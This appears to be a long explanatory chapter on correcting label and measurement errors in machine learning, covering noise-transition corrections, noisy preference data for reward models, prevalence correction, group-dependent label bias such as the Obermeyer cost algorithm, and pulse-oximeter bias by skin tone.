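The "forward" correction changes the predictions instead. If the model gives a lesion an 80% chance of being a melanoma, the chance that the pathologist records "melanoma" is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 65%. Training compares that 65% with the recorded label. Canola, the automatic relabelling method described earlier, uses the same conversion. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both corrections produce the same model as correct labels would.

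Patrini and colleagues tested them by flipping labels between similar classes. In CIFAR-10 they relabelled some trucks as automobiles and some deer as horses, for example. In CIFAR-100 they moved labels from each class to the next one in a group of five. Each figure in the table is the accuracy on a clean test set from a single run.

| Data and share flipped in affected classes | No correction | Backward, true T | Forward, true T | Forward, estimated T |
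|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 87.8% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 57.6% | 75.2% | 84.5% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 63.5% | 53.8% | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 17.1% | 36.8% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

Forward correction with the true matrix worked very well. Even in the last row, where most labels are wrong, the network scored almost the same as one trained on clean labels (68.5%). The errors were so regular that even a wrong label was good evidence of the true class.

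Backward correction did worse, and with 20% noise it was worse than no correction. The negative penalty is one likely reason. L₊ falls without limit as the model's probability for a recorded melanoma approaches 100%, so a network can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in the recorded labels.

Forward correction has a related weakness. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) gave networks the exact matrix and trained them for longer. Accuracy peaked early and then fell to the level of a network trained without correction. For a lesion recorded as "melanoma", the converted prediction is 0.05 + 0.75q, where q is the model's probability of melanoma, so it is highest when q is 100%. A network that can memorise each example therefore minimises its training loss by copying the recorded label, as it would without the correction. The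 matrix helps only while the network is learning patterns that many examples share. Patrini and colleagues computed the corrected loss on held-out noisy data during training, which might help developers decide when to stop.

### Where the error rates come from

In practice, developers aren't given the matrix, so Patrini and colleagues estimate it from unmistakable examples. Among lesions that are certainly melanomas, the share labelled "melanoma" is the true-positive rate. A model trained on the pathologist's labels should therefore give scores ranging from 5% for certain moles to 80% for certain melanomas. Its lowest score should then equal the false-positive rate, and the gap between its highest score and 100% should equal the share of melanomas the pathologist misses.

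This works only if such examples exist. If even the clearest lesions have only a 90% chance of being melanomas, the top score is 72.5%, and the method wrongly uses that as the true-positive rate. The mistake can't be detected from the labels alone, because a worse pathologist looking at clearer lesions would have produced the same data. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) give a general version of this example in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, and avoid the problem by assuming a particular mathematical relationship between an example's features and its class.

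The method can also pick the wrong examples. In the last row of the table, 60% of beavers had the label "dolphin" but only 40% of dolphins did, so the network gave its highest "dolphin" probabilities to pictures of beavers. That probably explains much of the drop to 15.9%, though Patrini and colleagues also point to the small number of pictures per class. A newer estimator, in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), avoids the problem by assuming that each label is more common in its own class than in any other.

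Error rates can also be estimated from repeated labels, as in the Dawid–Skene model. With two pathologists, there are five unknowns (how common melanoma is, and two error rates each) but only three independent frequencies in the data. With three pathologists, there are seven of each. *InstanT* (2023) contains a theorem that three informative labels are necessary and sufficient to determine the error rates for an example. The theorem requires independent labels, so it doesn't help with pathologists who make the same mistakes.

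The most direct way to estimate error rates is to relabel a small random sample carefully and count the errors. If the sample has 200 true melanomas and the original labels missed 40 of them, the estimated miss rate is 20%.

### When each example has its own error rate

Suppose 14% of lesions with a certain look are labelled "melanoma". The true share could be 12% if the labels have the error rates of the pathologist in the table, 10% if 5% of labels are flipped each way, or 14% if there are no errors. Other lesions help to rule out some of these explanations if one matrix applies to every lesion, but not if each kind of lesion has its own error rates. There is then one observed number for three unknowns, the true share and the two error rates.

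According to *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020), describing class-dependent noise with K classes takes K² constants, while describing example-dependent noise takes K² functions of the input. Researchers therefore add assumptions. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) describes one approach, which treats each example's matrix of error rates as a mixture of a few fixed matrices. Such assumptions may be sensible, but researchers generally cannot confirm them from noisy labels alone.

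The problem matters because human errors do depend on the example. Wei and colleagues compared human and artificial errors with the same transition matrix and found that the human errors did more harm.

### Noisy preferences and a few clean judgements

Error rates vary widely in preference data. Almost everyone will reject an answer that gets the time of a meeting wrong, but people may disagree about whether practical advice is better than sympathy. CleanRM, a method by Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), uses a few reliable judgements to estimate a separate pair of error rates for each response.

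A small network outputs the two rates, which are used to convert each recorded label r (1 for good, 0 for bad) into an estimate of the true label, (r − b) / J. The method then measures how far the converted data must move to match the clean data. The distance takes content into account, so two similar responses about meeting times count as close. Training adjusts the network's rates until the two sets match as closely as possible. Finally, a reward model trains on the noisy data with the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues, using each response's own rates.

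In the tests, the researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, with probabilities that varied between responses. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the correct labels that the reward model accounts for. A negative value means the model predicts worse than it would by always giving the average. TrainRef, the strongest rival method, also uses clean labels.

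| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Individual rates, forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using individual error rates helped, and language models trained with the resulting rewards also became safer. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 after training with CleanRM's reward model, 0.749 with TrainRef's and 0.665 with the uncorrected one.

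However, the noise was artificial, and the clean labels were the datasets' own ratings, which also contain errors, though probably fewer than in some other collections. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), confident-learning software flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of the labels in these three datasets, compared with 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The main comparison also lacks a reward model trained on the clean 5% alone, so it is hard to tell how much the other 95% contributed.

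PLC-DPO, by Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), uses no clean labels. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. During training, PLC-DPO measures how much the model has shifted towards the preferred response, relative to a frozen copy of the original model, and compares this margin with a running average over recent pairs. It treats a margin well above the average as evidence that the label is right, a margin well below it as evidence that the label is reversed, and a margin near it as evidence that the pair is close to a tie.

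These three possibilities receive weights that add up to one, and the weights determine how much training reinforces the label, reverses it, or discourages a strong preference either way. Training begins with ordinary DPO because early margins carry little information, and pairs with uncertain weights stay close to ordinary DPO throughout.

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with ordinary DPO in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. On average, PLC-DPO's responses scored higher than DPO's on a reward model 60.5% of the time, against 55.5% for the next-best method. In one test with 30% of the training labels reversed, PLC-DPO still won 61.9% of comparisons with a model trained by DPO on the original labels. A method that corrects for a single error rate won 26.9%.

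Reversing labels usually backfired in the experiments by Yeh and Li, but it helped in this study. Removing the option to reverse lowered the average win rate on four benchmarks from 59.0% to 51.6%. Partial, cautious reversals may be safer than flipping every suspect label, although the two studies used different data and scoring.

The weights are not estimates of how many labels are wrong. When 5% of labels were deliberately reversed, the average weight on "reversed" was 26.5%, and when 30% were reversed, it was 47%. Natural errors in the data could account for part of the excess. Training could also reinforce a model's mistakes, because the model's current preferences determine which labels are treated as reliable.

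### Correcting a percentage

Allowing for error rates is easiest when the goal is a single number, such as how common a disease is. If θ is the true share of positives, the observed share is θ × (true-positive rate) + (1 − θ) × (false-positive rate). Rearranging this gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (observed share − false-positive rate) / J.

If the pathologist from the table labels 14% of lesions as melanomas, the true share is (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 12%. In 1,000 lesions, that would be 120 melanomas and 880 moles. The pathologist would correctly label 96 of the melanomas and mislabel 44 of the moles, giving 140 melanoma labels, or 14% of the lesions.

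As before, dividing by J makes the estimate less precise. Even with exactly known error rates, this pathologist has to label about twice as many lesions as one who makes no errors to estimate the share equally precisely. A labeller with true- and false-positive rates of 55% and 45% would have to label more than 200 times as many.

The false-positive rate matters especially for rare events. Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if the true share is 0.1% and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the detections are false. They normally report the uncorrected share, but apply the formula when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of that share.

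*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the formula to language models that grade other models' answers. People grade a small sample to find the judge's error rates, and the formula uses those rates to correct its grades for the rest. Reusing the rates for another model saves money but can be risky, as Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. With shared error rates, one corrected comparison in the study confidently favoured the less accurate model.

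### Auditing machine labels

An audit can correct an estimate without error rates. Suppose a language model labels 9% of 100,000 job advertisements as remote. In a random sample of 1,000, careful readers find that 13% are remote, while the model labelled 9.5% as remote. The model's figure is 3.5 percentage points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the advertisements is 12.5%. The audit removes the bias, while using the large set of machine labels reduces the random error.

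Errors related to the outcome distort comparisons between labelled groups. Suppose 900 office jobs pay $100,000 each, 50 remote jobs pay $110,000 and another 50 remote jobs pay $130,000. The true pay gap is $20,000. If a model labelling the jobs mistakes exactly the 50 better-paid remote jobs for office jobs, the gap appears to be about $8,400. A correction based on the 50% miss rate assumes that the missed jobs pay the same as the remote jobs the model found, so it raises the estimated gap only to about $8,900.

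*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) reports this pattern in 35,618 LinkedIn advertisements. A language model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the missed ones paid about 8% more than similar ones it found. The model tended to detect remote work when it was mentioned at the top of a short advertisement, but better-paid jobs had longer advertisements. The estimated pay premium for remote work was about 9% using the model's labels and about 15% after correction. Checking only the jobs labelled remote would have revealed almost no errors, because the false-positive rate was below 1%.

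Farahat's correction uses an audit of both jobs that the model labelled remote and jobs that it did not. For each group of similar jobs, it adds the differences found in the audit, including differences in pay, to the figures from the machine labels. This accounts for the missed remote jobs being better paid. The audit has to cover many jobs labelled as office work, since the missed remote jobs are scattered among them, and one advertisement checked there can represent 300. The people reading the advertisements should not see the salary. In a small comparison, a reader who could see it seemed more inclined to call well-paid jobs remote, although the evidence was weak.

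### When a formula can replace relabelling

For a total or an average, correcting for known error rates can be as good as relabelling everything, and it takes far less work. It requires Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) to be well above zero, enough labels to offset the variance that correction adds, and error rates measured on a random sample of the same data. If the errors may be related to the outcome, the audit of that sample must also record the outcome.

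Adjusting for known error rates cannot replace relabelling where individual labels matter. A patient whose melanoma was recorded as a mole needs a new diagnosis, and adjusting a benchmark's total score does not fix a question with a wrong answer key.

Training a model falls in between. Forward correction nearly matched training on clean labels when researchers had created the errors from a known matrix, but real errors are less regular. Zhu and Kang tried five corrective algorithms on wrong answer keys, and all did worse than ordinary training on correct ones. Patrini and colleagues found much the same with Clothing1M, which has a million clothing photographs with error-prone labels and 50,000 with clean ones. They calculated the transition matrix from photographs that had both kinds of label. Forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%, while training on the 50,000 clean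 labels alone gave 75.2%. The best result, 80.4%, came from training on the million noisy labels with forward correction and then on the clean ones.

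## What if labels are wrong more often for some groups than for others?

Most of the corrections in the previous section apply one set of error rates to everybody, so they give wrong results if labellers make more mistakes about some groups than others. Suppose pathologists never mistake a mole for a melanoma, but miss 10% of melanomas on pale skin and 30% on dark skin. A model trained on their labels can detect skin colour from the photographs, so if two patients each have a true risk of 20%, it will estimate 18% for the one with pale skin and 14% for the one with dark skin. A clinic that refers everyone above 15% will refer only the patient with pale skin.

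Developers could correct the estimates for each group separately if they knew both miss rates, but they rarely do. In some datasets there is no error rate to find, because the label records something other than what users want to know.

### Construct gaps and biased measurements

Li and colleagues separate these two problems. A construct gap exists when the label records something other than what people want to predict. For example, courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the label records whether police arrest the defendant again. Label measurement bias exists when the label records the right thing, but less accurately for one group. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, miss dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model trained on those readings to adjust ventilators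 could respond too late for Black patients.

In Tal's terms, measurement bias makes the recorded label differ from the intended one, while a construct gap makes the intended label differ from the target. The two problems need different repairs. A better oximeter would fix the oxygen readings, but recording arrests more carefully would not turn them into a record of crimes. The two can also occur together, along with prejudice among the people who supply the labels. For example, an employer who treats promotions as a sign of skill has a construct gap, and the managers who decided the promotions may also have been prejudiced.

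Labels alone cannot reveal either problem. In Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, about a third of the men and a tenth of the women earn more than $50,000 a year. Those labels may be accurate records of income, but they are biased against women if a company uses them as a sign of skill.

Measurement bias is just as hard to see. If oximeters show low oxygen in 7% of both white and Black patients, the condition may be equally common in the two groups. But the readings would be the same if the true rates were 7.8% in white patients and 10% in Black patients, and the device missed 10% of cases in white patients and 30% in Black patients without ever raising a false alarm.

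### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th.

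The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It did not use race. The researchers compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

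The bias came from choosing cost as the label. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, and distrust of the health system. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. An algorithm that predicts these costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

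To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also used the hospital's data to train three new algorithms that differed only in the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm scored highest. The three middle columns show those patients' share of the hospital's total.

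| Label used in training | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The new algorithm was worse at finding expensive patients, but almost as good at finding those with avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays). Care management mainly prevents those avoidable costs, so the programmes would have lost little by switching.

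Human oversight corrected only a small part of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while picking the ones with the most predicted illnesses would have made it 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

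The count of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too, because it includes only diagnosed illnesses. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), so their records may omit more illnesses. In that case, the true gap is larger than the researchers measured.

### Fairness tests that use the same labels

The cost algorithm looked fair when judged by its own label. Black and white patients with the same score later incurred similar costs, for example $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. This property, called calibration, is a common test of fairness. If the label understates one group's needs, an algorithm can pass the test by understating them as well.

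Other popular tests have the same weakness. Equal opportunity requires a model to find the same share of the positive examples in each group, and equalised odds requires equal false-positive rates as well. Suppose an employer has rated 200 men and 200 women, and 100 people in each group are good at the job. Managers rated all 100 of the good men as good, but only 50 of the good women, overlooking those who had taken a career break. A model that copies these ratings exactly will pass both tests, even though it rejects half of the good women. If a model instead accepts everyone who is good at the job and nobody else, it will fail equalised odds, because the 50 overlooked women will count as false positives. The false-positive rate will be 50 in 150 for women and zero for men.

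The outcome also depends on how the errors arose. Suppose instead that managers overlooked 60 of the 100 good women at random. Nothing in the records distinguishes those 60 from the other 40, so a model trained for accuracy rejects all 100, since most women like them have a bad rating. Checking for equal opportunity now reveals the problem, because the model accepts all the good men but none of the 40 women with correct ratings, who are a random sample of the good women.

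Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analysed random labelling errors that are more common for one group than another. They proved that, under certain conditions, training a model to satisfy equal opportunity on the biased labels produces the best model for the true ones. Equalised odds does not work, because when some qualified women are wrongly labelled as unqualified, accepting all the qualified women looks like a high false-positive rate. Demographic parity requires a model to give positive answers to the same share of each group, whatever the labels are, and they found this inadequate too.

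A developer who doesn't know whether the managers' mistakes were random therefore doesn't know whether to trust the equal-opportunity test.

### Reweighting the examples

Jiang and Nachum, in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, try to undo the bias by changing how much each example counts in training. They model a labeller who wants to be accurate but has a certain amount of bias against a group, and they assume that the resulting labels are as close to the truth as that much bias allows. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

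This assumption leads to a simple formula. If the true labels satisfy demographic parity, then for members of the disadvantaged group

true odds of a positive label = recorded odds × e^λ,

where λ depends on the size of the bias. Training can apply the same correction by giving the group's positive examples a weight of e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and its negative examples a weight of 1 / (1 + e^λ). Suppose 25% of women with certain qualifications have a good rating, which is odds of 1 to 3, and λ is 1.1, so that e^λ is about 3. The good ratings then get a weight of 0.75 and the bad ones 0.25. A model trained with these weights learns odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. Everyone outside the group keeps equal weights.

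Nobody knows λ in advance, so the computer searches for it. It first trains a model with equal weights and checks how far the group's share of positive predictions falls below the overall share. It then raises λ in proportion to the shortfall, recalculates the weights and trains again. In the experiments, this process ran for 100 rounds.

Jiang and Nachum compared this with three alternatives on five datasets, using four definitions of fairness. Their method came closest to satisfying the chosen definition in 15 of the 20 comparisons. On Adult, it cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004 and raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%. However, they had to measure those errors against the recorded labels. If the labels are biased, some of the new "errors" may be correct answers, and the test can't show how many.

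They therefore ran another experiment in which they knew the correct labels. They relabelled 20% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as "2". Standard training on these labels gave an accuracy of 88.2% on correctly labelled test images. Reweighting raised it to 97.0%, close to the 97.9% from training on correct labels, and the best alternative method reached 94.1%. But the researchers had correctly told the algorithm that 10% of digits should be 2s, so the experiment shows how well reweighting works when its fairness condition is true.

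The method would do harm if its condition were false. Melanoma is rarer among people with dark skin, so forcing a model to diagnose it equally often in every group would produce many false alarms in dark-skinned patients. Equal opportunity doesn't assume that every group has the same rate, but it is defined in terms of the people who are actually positive, and the developers don't know who they are. In practice the algorithm uses the recorded positives, so it is vulnerable to the problem of the overlooked women with career breaks.

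*ProbLog4Fairness* lets developers write their assumptions about how the bias arose as a small program that becomes part of the model. The paper tests this on celebrity photographs inconsistently labelled for whether the person's mouth was slightly open. The method improved the model's score against a cleaned set of labels, and did better when the assumptions covered several facial attributes together. It still depends on someone knowing enough about the labelling to write the right program.

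### When more labels widen the gap

A common response to an unfair model is to collect more data about the people it serves badly. Labels are expensive, so developers often use active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples that would be most useful to label next. Some versions also try to pick examples that will make the model fairer.

Li and colleagues tested what such methods do when the labels are biased. In the Adult dataset, they treated income as a stand-in for a target such as deserved income. They simulated this target by changing randomly chosen women's labels from low to high until women had the same share of high labels as men. The algorithms were given only the original labels, starting with ten labels and adding one at a time up to 200. The researchers then scored the models against both the original labels and the simulated target.

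With a method called fair active learning, the model was more accurate for women than for men when measured by the original labels, and this difference shrank as the data grew. But the model was less accurate for women when measured by the target, and that difference widened with more data.

A model that starts by predicting a low income for everyone shows how this can happen. Its predictions match the original labels for 90% of the women and 67% of the men, but they match the target for only 67% of the women. As the model learns the pattern in the original labels, its predictions for men improve against both the labels and the target, while its predictions for women still follow labels that understate their incomes.

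An algorithm that collects more examples from whichever group has the lower recorded accuracy would also have chosen men, the wrong group to help. Of the five methods for choosing examples, the one that looked fairest when judged by the original labels was the least fair when judged by the target. The other methods, including picking examples at random, showed a similar pattern, so the problem was not specific to active learning.

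A second experiment used real labels. About ten crowd workers had judged whether each of 1,471 tweets was offensive, and the researchers kept the judgement of whichever worker was most biased against African American English. They compared these judgements with older labels from workers who had been told to consider the context. As the amount of data grew, the difference in accuracy between tweets in African American English and other tweets approached zero on the biased labels but increased on the older ones. Scores based on the recorded labels may therefore not reveal the harm done by adding data. The experiments don't show how often more data does harm in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose the most biased worker and simulated the target for Adult.

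Ceccon and colleagues used the artificial faults described earlier to compare the effects of biased labels and underrepresentation in seven datasets. They found that biased labels made models discriminate more. The worst results came from combining biased labels with features that reveal who belongs to the disadvantaged group, such as a name on a job application.

This combination is harmful because a model can reproduce the bias in a group's labels only if it can recognise the group's members. Suppose a fifth of qualified applicants are women, and managers wrongly reject 60% of those women. If the model cannot distinguish women from men, only 12% of the qualified applicants in its training data have the wrong label, and it accepts all the qualified applicants. If it can distinguish them, it learns that qualified women are usually rejected, and rejects them too. Deleting the column for sex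 does not prevent this if other features reveal it, just as leaving out race did not make the hospital algorithm fair.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination but, as Ceccon and colleagues note, it doesn't specify how. A provider that only counts how many people from each group are in the data could miss that the labels are wrong more often for some groups, which is the more damaging fault.

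### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that giving a model more information can make it worse at predicting the outcome people care about. Developers usually assume that more information can only help, since training will ignore whatever is useless. This holds for predicting the recorded label, at least with enough data.

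Suppose two people each had two arrests last year. One lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where police make an arrest for one offence in two, and the other in a lightly policed one, where they make an arrest for one in five. The first probably committed about four offences and the second about ten. Suppose also that people with any arrests commit an average of four offences a year in both neighbourhoods, and that people tend to move halfway back to that average the following year. The first person will then commit four offences and have two arrests, and the second will commit seven and have 1.4 arrests.

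A model that predicts arrests from past arrests alone gives both people the same score. If developers add the neighbourhood, the model correctly predicts more arrests for the first person. A judge who treats the score as a measure of future crime will then consider the wrong person more dangerous.

The general condition uses four quantities: the true outcome Y, the proxy label Y′, the features X already in the model, and the extra feature Z. If the model's prediction changes linearly with Z, leaving Z out gives equal or better predictions of Y whenever

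Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The "| X" restricts the comparison to people with the same other features. In the example, among people with the same number of past arrests, heavier policing goes with more future arrests but fewer future crimes. Adding the neighbourhood as a feature therefore moves the predictions in the wrong direction.

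An extra feature can make predictions of Y worse even when the signs agree. The proof implies that this happens whenever, among people with the same X, the variance the feature adds to the predictions is more than twice the predictions' covariance with Y. A feature that strongly predicts the proxy but only weakly predicts the true outcome can have this effect. But if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, the usual advice is right and more information helps.

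Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied this to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They had records of later arrests but not of later crimes, so they simulated the crimes under different assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood gave better predictions of crime if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record. Including it gave better predictions if people from those areas were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The researchers could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was true.

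The researchers tested real outcomes on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and one with only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients. Removing features can therefore help a developer who has to use a poor label, though replacing the label addresses the cause.

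### Evidence from outside the labels

In image segmentation, a label is an outline of an object, and a model learns to draw such outlines. Parikh and colleagues used face photographs to measure how badly biased labels can distort a fairness test, a distortion they call the "biased ruler" effect. They shrank the outlines on some of the women's photographs, left the men's unchanged, and scored a model by how much its outlines overlapped with the labels. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the model scored 11.4 points lower for women than for men on the altered labels and 5.5 points lower on the original ones. With three-quarters shrunk, the gap fell to 10.0 points on the altered labels but rose to 17.0 on the original ones. Someone with only the altered labels would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer.

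They also adapted confident learning to look for biased labels without any clean ones, checking each pixel's label and adding up the suspected errors for each group. In the face experiment, the suspected error rate for women rose from 3.1% with no altered outlines to 15.0% with half of them altered, while the rate for men stayed near 3%. When all the women's outlines were altered, the signal weakened because the model had learned to draw the smaller outlines itself. In skin-lesion images, the suspected rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers altered anything. The labels for darker skin could be worse, or lesions on darker skin could be harder to outline.

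In the face experiment with half the outlines altered, standard remedies did not reduce the true gap between groups, whether they imposed fairness conditions or treated the errors as ordinary noise. On the skin lesions, they narrowed the gap from 19.6 points to between 13 and 15. Parikh and colleagues got smaller gaps, 0.5 points on the faces and about 7 on the lesions, by also using information about which group had the more reliable labels. Their model learns a separate outlining style for each group, then outlines every new image in the style of the group with the more reliable labels.

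When software chose the reliable group by checking which group's labels the model learned more easily, the gap on the faces shrank only to 4.2 points. The researchers recommend that an expert make or confirm the choice, or that developers check it against a verified sample. If no group has reliable labels, the method reproduces the bias.

In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) trace a model's wrong answers back to the training examples that contributed most to them. If many of those examples belong to one group, their labels are worth checking. However, the method needs test labels to decide which answers are wrong, so it could miss a bias that affects training and test labels alike.

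Researchers who have established a bias usually had a second measurement of the outcome they cared about. Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs, and the fault in pulse oximeters was discovered because doctors had also measured some patients' oxygen from blood samples. Some crime can also be measured without police records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle, and another that used the movement of mobile phones to measure speeding. They suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people when collecting it for everyone would cost too much. Such a sample may be too small to train a model on, but it can show whether a proxy's errors differ between groups and whether using a feature helps or harms.

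## What can be done about errors in the recorded inputs?

A model trained on accurate labels can still fail if its inputs were recorded with errors. The damage depends largely on whether the same errors occur in training and in use.

### Random error makes relationships look weaker

Suppose a severity score rises by one point, on average, for each percentage point of blood oxygen a patient loses. A researcher tries to estimate that slope using a sensor that is right on average but has random errors. Let X be the true oxygen level, U the sensor's error, W = X + U the recorded reading, Y the score and β the true slope. The best straight line through the records has the slope

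Cov(W, Y) / Var(W) = β × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U)).

The error doesn't change the covariance, because it is unrelated to the score, but it adds to the input's variance, which is the denominator of the slope. If the true values have a variance of 9 and the errors a variance of 3, the slope shrinks to 9/12, or 0.75, of its true size. Statisticians call this attenuation, and collecting more readings of the same quality does not remove it.

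A model with several inputs partly makes up for the loss. Gruber and colleagues explain that it shifts some of the effect of a badly measured input onto related inputs with less error. For example, breathing rate might get some of the weight that belongs to oxygen.

Attenuation is misleading when the goal is to estimate how strongly oxygen affects severity, but it is useful when the goal is only to predict severity. If the values follow bell curves, patients whose readings are 4 points below average are, on average, only 3 points below it, because some of them have low readings only because their sensor read too low. The attenuated slope of 0.75 accounts for this, so replacing it with the true slope would make the predictions too extreme.

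### Changing the instrument on one side only

That reasoning fails if the sensor changes between training and use. For the same example, the table gives the average squared error that the sensor adds to the predicted score. In the last column, the poor sensor also reads 2 points too high for everyone.

| Sensor in training | Sensor in use | Random error only | Random error and 2 points too high |
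|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Accurate | Poor | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| Poor | Accurate | 0.56 | 2.81 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 0 | 0 |

Using an accurate sensor only in training makes the predictions worse, because the model then treats the old sensor's poor readings as accurate. Using the accurate sensor only after training helps if the old sensor's errors were purely random. But if the old sensor also read too high, the model still subtracts that error from the new readings, and its predictions are worse than they would be with the old sensor.

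Mismatches like this are common in medicine. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of blood pressure. Researchers often average several standardised readings, while clinics have less time and use different devices. In simulations, such differences could distort predicted risks so much that a model might no longer be clinically useful. A constant shift is easy to miss because it leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. A model can also create its own mismatch. If it was trained on weights that patients reported, and doctors then start weighing the patients they are worried about, the weights are no longer all measured as they were in the training data.

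### How skin tone affects pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter usually clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Haemoglobin absorbs the two wavelengths in different proportions depending on whether it is carrying oxygen, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. The reference method is a blood sample from an artery, which is often painful and captures only one moment. Skin pigment also absorbs light, which can raise the oximeter's reading.

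The roughly threefold racial gap in missed cases mentioned earlier comes from a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, reports that among patients with readings of 92–96%, true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients. Race is a crude stand-in for skin tone, so more recent studies have measured skin colour with instruments.

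*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest studies on this subject. It tested five fingertip devices that England's health service had supplied for home use during the COVID-19 pandemic, comparing 11,018 readings with blood samples from 903 intensive-care patients. At the same true oxygen saturation, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

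That had a large effect on missed cases, even though it sounds small. Patients at home were told to seek help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 7.6–62.2% of readings for dark skin and 1.2–26.9% for light skin, depending on the device. False alarms were less common for dark skin.

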